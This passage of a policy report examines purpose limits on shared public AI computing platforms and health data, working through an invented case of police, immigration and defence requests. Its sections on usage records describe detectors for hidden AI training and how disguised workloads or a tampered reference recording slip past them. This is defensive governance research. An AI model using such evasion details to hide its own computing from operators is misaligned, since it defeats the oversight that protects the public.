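When the government set up the AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models, it promised the institute priority access to the computers. In February 2025 it renamed the body the AI Security Institute and gave more weight to crime, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. It also announced that the institute would work with the Defence Ministry's science laboratory. The institute could therefore use the computers for more security work without any change to their access terms.

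The government argues that someone independent of the companies has to test powerful models for such dangers, and that the tests need large computers. That is a good reason to give the institute computing time, but not other users' datasets. Access to those would need a separate decision by whoever holds them.

### EuroHPC and its AI Factories

EuroHPC, a joint body of the EU, participating countries and private partners, buys and runs supercomputers. Since 2024 it has also supported AI Factories, centres that help researchers and companies, especially small companies, train models on these machines. EuroHPC allocates the EU's share of computing time, and the countries that helped pay for a machine allocate theirs.

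EuroHPC began with a clearer limit on military use than the American and British platforms. Its 2021 regulation directed the supercomputers towards civilian applications, and Horizon Europe, the EU research programme that provides some of its money, funds only civil research. But in July 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing the next Horizon Europe programme, which starts in 2028, to support dual-use research.

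Supporters of the change argue that the same technology often serves both civil and military purposes. A model that finds flooded roads in satellite images could also find damaged bridges for an army, and they say Europe wastes money if it pays for the work twice. Russia's invasion of Ukraine has made this argument more urgent. Many universities prefer to keep civil and military programmes apart because they worry about secrecy, export controls and losing foreign partners. Some German universities have committed to civilian research only.

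Both sides mainly argue about which projects should get money and computing time. Neither position settles what happens to a dataset that a hospital contributed under the civilian rule. If the rule changed, the hospital's earlier terms would protect the data only if they were written into the dataset's licence or into law.

### The European Health Data Space

The EU has written such limits into law for health data. The European Health Data Space regulation, which took effect in March 2025, governs when researchers, companies and public bodies can reuse medical records and similar data. It shows how detailed the rules for a shared computing platform could be, although the Health Data Space is not one itself.

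An applicant can get data for these purposes:

- protecting public health, including monitoring epidemics and the safety of medicines
- health policy and regulation
- official health statistics
- teaching in health and care at vocational or university level
- scientific research related to health or care, including product development and the training and testing of AI
- improving treatment and the delivery of care.

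Only public bodies, or contractors working for them, may use the data for the first three purposes. The regulation also forbids anyone to use the data for:

- decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data
- less favourable job offers, insurance or loans
- advertising or marketing
- developing harmful products, such as weapons, illegal drugs or tobacco
- activities that conflict with ethical rules in national law.

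The lists restrict how data can be used, whatever type of organization is using it. An army hospital could apply to study the treatment of burns, but an arms manufacturer could not use the same records to design a weapon that causes burns. An immigration office that obtained data for health statistics could not use it to choose people for deportation, because that would be a harmful decision.

The permit procedure works as follows:

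1. The applicant tells a national health data access body which data it wants, for what purpose and with what safeguards.
2. The access body checks the purpose against the lists and normally decides within three months, though it can take three more.
3. If it grants a permit, it collects the data from the hospitals or other custodians. It supplies anonymous data where possible, and otherwise replaces names with codes.
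4. The applicant works in a secure environment and can take out only results that contain no personal data.

A permit can last up to ten years, with one extension. The access body must publish the permits it grants, and it can revoke them and exclude a user for up to five years. The most serious breaches, such as using data for a forbidden purpose or trying to identify patients, can lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover. Patients can opt out, although countries may make exceptions for some important public uses.

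The procedure improves on the Genesis contracts because a body other than the user judges each purpose and the public can see the result. But three to six months is a long wait for a researcher with a simple question. The regulation controls only data obtained through its own procedure, so it leaves in place national laws that let the police demand a patient's file directly from a hospital.

Most of the rules on reuse apply from March 2029. Those for some categories, including genetic data, apply from March 2031, so nobody can have tested the lists yet.

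### The terms side by side

The auditors of the American, British and EuroHPC platforms mainly check finances and management. No published rule for these platforms seems to make an outside body responsible for checking whether a contributed dataset is still used for its original purpose.

| Platform | Stated purpose | Excluded uses | Who approves access | Who audits | Who can change the terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
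| Genesis Mission | Science, energy and national security | Unlawful uses; personal data unless authorised; some foreign access | Energy Department for projects; lead researchers for members; custodians for their data | Energy Department, its inspector general and Congress's audit office | The president for the order; the department and its partners for contracts |
| National AI Research Resource pilot | AI research and education | No general ban on defence work apparent | NSF and its partners | NSF's inspector general and Congress's audit office, under general powers | NSF, unless Congress legislates |
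| UK AI Research Resource | AI research and innovation | No general ban on defence work apparent | The government and UKRI | National Audit Office, under general powers | The government and UKRI |
| EuroHPC | Research, public services and innovation, with a civilian focus in the 2021 regulation | Military work where a call is limited to civil uses | EuroHPC for the EU's share; participating countries for theirs | European Court of Auditors | EU member states' ministers for the regulation; EuroHPC's governing board for access policy |
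| European Health Data Space | Six listed health-related purposes | Five listed uses, including weapons and harmful decisions | National health data access bodies | The access bodies, which must have the secure environments audited | The European Parliament and member states' ministers |

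## A worked test: applying the safeguards to a shared AI platform

This invented case is set in an EU country in 2030. The health ministry places ten million hospital records on the national AI platform to train a model that estimates a person's risk of serious disease. It replaces patients' names with codes and keeps the list that links names to codes. The records include home addresses because the researchers want to study air pollution. The ministry remains the custodian of the records, and a separate operator runs the computers. The project has an allocation of 100,000 hours on GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Its contract limits the data, the model and the computing time to medical research.

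The police ask for one patient's record, the immigration agency asks for addresses in bulk, and a defence body asks for the trained model and the unused computing time.

### One patient's record

The police are investigating a murder and think their suspect went to hospital with a knife wound that night. A judge has ordered disclosure of the record.

Purpose limitation would not stop them, because a valid law on criminal investigations overrides it. The European Health Data Space regulation would not stop them either, because it does not apply when law-enforcement authorities process personal data (EU Monitor, *Legal provisions of COM(2022)197*, 2025).

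The codes would narrow the request because the operator cannot look up a name it does not have. The police would have to go to the ministry or the hospital. The hospital is the better choice because it would have faced the same order without the platform, and its staff can release the notes about the wound without the patient's psychiatric history. The contract should therefore require the operator to send the police to the hospital, although the contract could not override an order addressed to the operator.

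Even if codes replaced names, someone who knew the suspect's age, address and date of admission could probably find the record. An access log would record that search but not prevent it.

Only a legal privilege, like the American Certificate of Confidentiality, would prevent disclosure of the platform's copy. It would do little for this patient if the hospital still had to hand over the original. There is also little reason to want the patient protected from disclosure in a murder case with a judge's order.

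### A million addresses

The immigration agency sends the ministry one million names and dates of birth and asks for each person's latest address. The platform has made this request easier, since before it the agency would have had to approach every hospital.

If the agency applied for a permit under the Health Data Space, the access body should refuse, even though the agency is a public body, because deportation is not a permitted purpose. TEHDAS's non-binding *Guideline for health data access bodies on minimum categories and limitations* (2026) advises access bodies to check that an applicant's legal mandate covers the specific purpose. But the agency could avoid the permit procedure if it had a general access power over the ministry.

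A statute with conditions for each name, like the one for US tax addresses, would narrow the request if someone checked the names. Suppose the ministry leaves this to a matching program, which attaches 1 per cent of the names to the wrong person:

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000 wrong matches

At an error rate of 1 per cent across a million names, the ministry would send immigration officers the addresses of 10,000 people they had not asked about. At 0.1 per cent, it would send 1,000. Both rates are assumptions, and the real one would depend on the quality of both lists. The share of wrong addresses could also be higher than the error rate. If only 250,000 of the names produced an address, 10,000 mistakes would be 4 per cent of the addresses sent. Spending five minutes checking each of the 250,000 would take one official almost 21,000 hours, or about twelve years of full-time work.

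The ministry could prevent the agency from getting addresses from the platform by not uploading them. The researchers need to know how polluted the air is at each patient's home, so the ministry could calculate this beforehand and upload only the pollution figure. The agency could still ask for addresses held elsewhere, but the platform would not have made them easier to get.

The agency might request statistics instead of access to records. *Anonymisation, pseudonymisation and secure processing environments* explains that the Health Data Space lets applicants request an anonymous statistical answer. A count of foreign-born patients on each street could guide officers, as the census tables did in 1942. The access body would therefore need to apply the same purpose test to statistics as to records.

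### The model and the spare computing time

By the time the defence body writes, the ministry has trained the model and deleted the records from the platform. The defence body wants to use the model to predict which recruits will fall ill. It also wants the ministry's remaining 40,000 GPU-hours for a project of its own.

If the defence body had asked for access to a database, the ministry could have stopped later searches by closing the defence body's account. A copy of the model, however, would keep working after the permission for its training data had ended, even on recruits who had never been patients. As in Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier's hospital example, data protection law would not stop the transfer of an anonymous model, and a national security exemption might also cover the scoring of recruits.

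The contract is a bigger obstacle. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposes a set of standard terms called the Montreal Data License. Under its research option, a user may reuse a trained model only for research and may not make it available to anyone else. A similar clause would prevent the transfer if the ministry wanted to refuse. But the ministry and the defence body belong to the same government and could agree to change the terms.

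Computing time raises a different problem because an hour on a GPU contains no information about anyone, so there is no data subject (the person whom data describe). If a health project's hours go to a defence project, no patient's data rights are affected and a data protection authority has no obvious reason to step in. The change harms other researchers waiting for the machine. Data protection law would cover any personal data in the defence project, but not the decision about who gets the computer.

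The operator could move the hours to a new project, or the ministry could add defence researchers to its existing project. The ministry could also keep the project's name and members but use the hours for different work, which would be the hardest change to notice.

The allocation terms could require unused hours to return to a common pool, so that the defence body would have to apply for them like anyone else. They could also require fresh approval for any change of users or purpose. There is a good case for flexibility because unused hours can't be saved for later. The terms could let the operator lend spare time quickly to other medical projects, but require a slower procedure for anything outside the original purpose.

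| Request | Law | System design | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| One record | The judge's order narrows access to that record | Codes narrow the places to ask; a log reveals searches | Sends the police to the hospital but cannot block an order |
| A million addresses | A ban would prevent it; checked conditions would narrow it; a general access power would allow it | Leaving addresses out prevents use of the platform's copy | Prevents it only if no law compels disclosure and the ministry refuses |
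| The model | Data protection law may not restrict the transfer | Keeping the model on the platform narrows its use | Prevents the transfer until the parties change the terms |
| Computing time | Data protection law does not cover reassignment | Usage records reveal some changes | Prevents reassignment without a new application, if the terms require one |

### Purpose limits for trained models

Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose a rule that would tie a model to the purposes for which its training data were collected. This would give the ministry a legal reason to refuse. Their second rule would require anyone who trains a model on a dataset, even an anonymous one, to prove why the data were originally collected and keep to that purpose. The defence body therefore could not get around the first rule by asking for anonymised records and training its own model.

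In the invented case, the ministry would have to take these steps:

1. Check that the disease-risk model fits the purpose for which hospitals collected the records.
2. Assess how others might reuse the model, including in ways the ministry does not intend.
3. Register the model in a public database if any likely reuse is high-risk, such as screening job applicants.
4. Wait for a supervisory authority's decision before publishing the model for anyone to download.

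The authority could require hosted access instead of allowing publication. Under hosted access, the ministry keeps the model file and approved users send queries to the model. The ministry could then cut off a user who broke the rules. In their January 2024 preprint, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argued that the EU's AI Act, then close to adoption, would leave a gap here because it regulated high-risk uses but not the transfer of a model to a new owner.

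One objection is that nobody could enforce such a rule. In the abstract of the published article, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe existing purpose limitation as "often impossible to enforce" for powerful AI models, and their version would have some of the same problems. A user could build the model into a larger system, or train it further until its origin was hard to prove, and a public register would not list secret copies. Hosted access answers much of this objection because it keeps the model file from circulating. It would not help if the government ordered the ministry to hand the file over, and an EU rule might not bind a defence body acting on national security grounds.

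The other objection is that purpose limits can prevent research. Funta and Kohlenz point out in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies rarely collect customer data to train models and often want to reuse what they have. The same is true of hospitals. The *Response to Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada Consultation Proposals* (2020), which supports purpose limits, acknowledges the argument that designers cannot identify every relevant purpose in advance. A model built to predict heart disease might turn out to detect a drug's side effects.

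Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that their rule would help research, because patients are more willing to volunteer data if they trust that the results will not be misused. The evidence on participation supports this only modestly. A better reply is that how much research the rule would prevent depends on how broadly the purpose is worded. Their example of a purpose, "medical care", would probably cover research on side effects. It would also let an army hospital use the model to treat soldiers, but it would not cover using the model to reject recruits. If the purpose were "public benefit", the rule would prevent no research, but it would also restrict almost nothing.

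### What usage records reveal

To enforce the allocation terms, the operator has to notice when a project changes. Computing providers already record chip-hours, hardware type, power draw and network traffic, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). From these records, the operator could tell if the ministry's project became active again after the ministry had said it was finished, but not what the project was doing.

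The operator could ask customers how they plan to use the platform, but their answers are hard to verify, as *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes. Providers also do not normally look at customers' code or data without permission, unless the law compels them or they need to keep the system running, according to *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024).

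In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether indirect signals are enough to detect AI training. They took nine readings a second from GPUs, including temperature, power and memory use. Their program distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy, without seeing any data or code, but wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work as training. Because it judged the readings in 30-second stretches, a chip doing only permitted work would produce about 88 false flags a day if the operator acted on every stretch. The program caught only 43 to 87 per cent of training disguised in unfamiliar ways that exploited knowledge of how the program worked. The method also works only if users cannot falsify the readings.

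A sensor outside the chip avoids that last problem. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to one GPU's power supply, recorded the permitted work as a reference, and looked for departures from it. The system detected all 188 episodes of hidden training in the main test, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. But the system could fail without warning if someone tampered with the reference recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of reference data completely hid one kind of disguised training.

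It may also be possible to detect AI training by monitoring a whole building's power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which this method caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a 1 per cent false-alarm rate. The best disguise hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the method still caught at least 87 per cent of the disguised runs. In small-scale tests, that disguise required roughly two to four times as much computing to get the same result.

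These methods detect whether a chip is training a model, and the ministry had permission to train one. They could expose a defence team that had approval only to run the disease-risk model but secretly trained it further. They could not show that a training run approved for patients was now being used for recruits, because the two could draw power in much the same way. To check the purpose, an auditor would need to see the code and project files and talk to the people involved.

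### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing makes such an audit harder. It uses hardware to encrypt data and models while they are in use, so the operator cannot read them. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that this slowed a well-configured model's answers to queries by about 1 to 3 per cent and training on eight GPUs by 10 to 13 per cent. They work for a confidential-computing company and measured speed, not security. Their eight-GPU result updates Ansari's account from two months earlier, which described the technology as limited to single GPUs, but they tested only one machine, not a large cluster.

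This benefits the ministry's patients, because an order to the operator would produce only encrypted records. But the same protection would hide the defence body's project from the operator. It also disables the tools that normally show in detail what a GPU is doing. Asad and Grunseid found that the protection did not increase energy use, so checks based on power use might still work, but they did not test such checks.

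The ministry could enforce a purpose limit through attestation, in which the hardware produces a signed digital fingerprint of the software a machine has loaded. The ministry could encrypt the hospital records and release the key only to a machine whose fingerprint matched that of the approved training program. A program that exported addresses would have a different fingerprint and would not get the key.

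This would stop an operator or researcher from changing the program unnoticed, but the ministry could still approve another program, or a court could order it to. The fingerprint also shows only which software ran, not how someone later used the model. Ansari judges that proving such facts about AI work to a regulator still requires research and development. *SoK* (2025), a review of confidential computing in public clouds, concludes that current services still require some trust in the provider, and that governments can press providers for access to customers' data.

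### Access in an emergency

These controls all take time, and an emergency may not allow it. Suppose a new disease appears and the ministry's model could show who needs a vaccine first. According to TEHDAS, a public health body should get a decision under the Health Data Space within two months, or three if there is good reason for delay. If cases doubled every week, there would be 256 times as many after eight weeks.

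The argument for flexible access is therefore strong, but custodians also find it hardest to refuse access during an emergency. Congress suspended census confidentiality during a war, and officials running Zhengzhou's epidemic response misused the city's health codes. A general exception for emergencies would let the receiving agency decide what counts as an emergency.

Independent approval can be quick. An on-call judge or access-body official could decide within an hour whether police may see the record of a kidnapped child who needs medicine. If an hour is too long, police could use the record first and the approver could review that use afterwards, as the Eurodac rules allow, but a refusal would then come too late to undo it.

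Emergency access should also end automatically, perhaps after three days, unless the approver renews it. The 1942 census provision expired only after five years. Short limits work better for borrowed computing time than for records, because the operator can give the machines back to the researchers, whereas someone may have already copied the records.

Publishing requests would let outsiders see how often agencies claimed an emergency and how often the approver refused, though it would not stop a bad request. Some notices would have to wait until an investigation was over. Article 89 of the Health Data Space regulation (official text on EUR-Lex) already has a similar rule for foreign governments' demands for non-personal health data. Whoever receives such a demand must tell the original data holder before complying, but can delay the notice while secrecy is necessary for law enforcement.

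The immigration agency would struggle to qualify, because finding a million people takes months, which gives a parliament time to debate the request. The defence body might have a good claim to the spare GPUs for a few days during an attack or an epidemic. Its claim to a copy of the model would be much weaker, because the ministry could run the model itself and send back the results.
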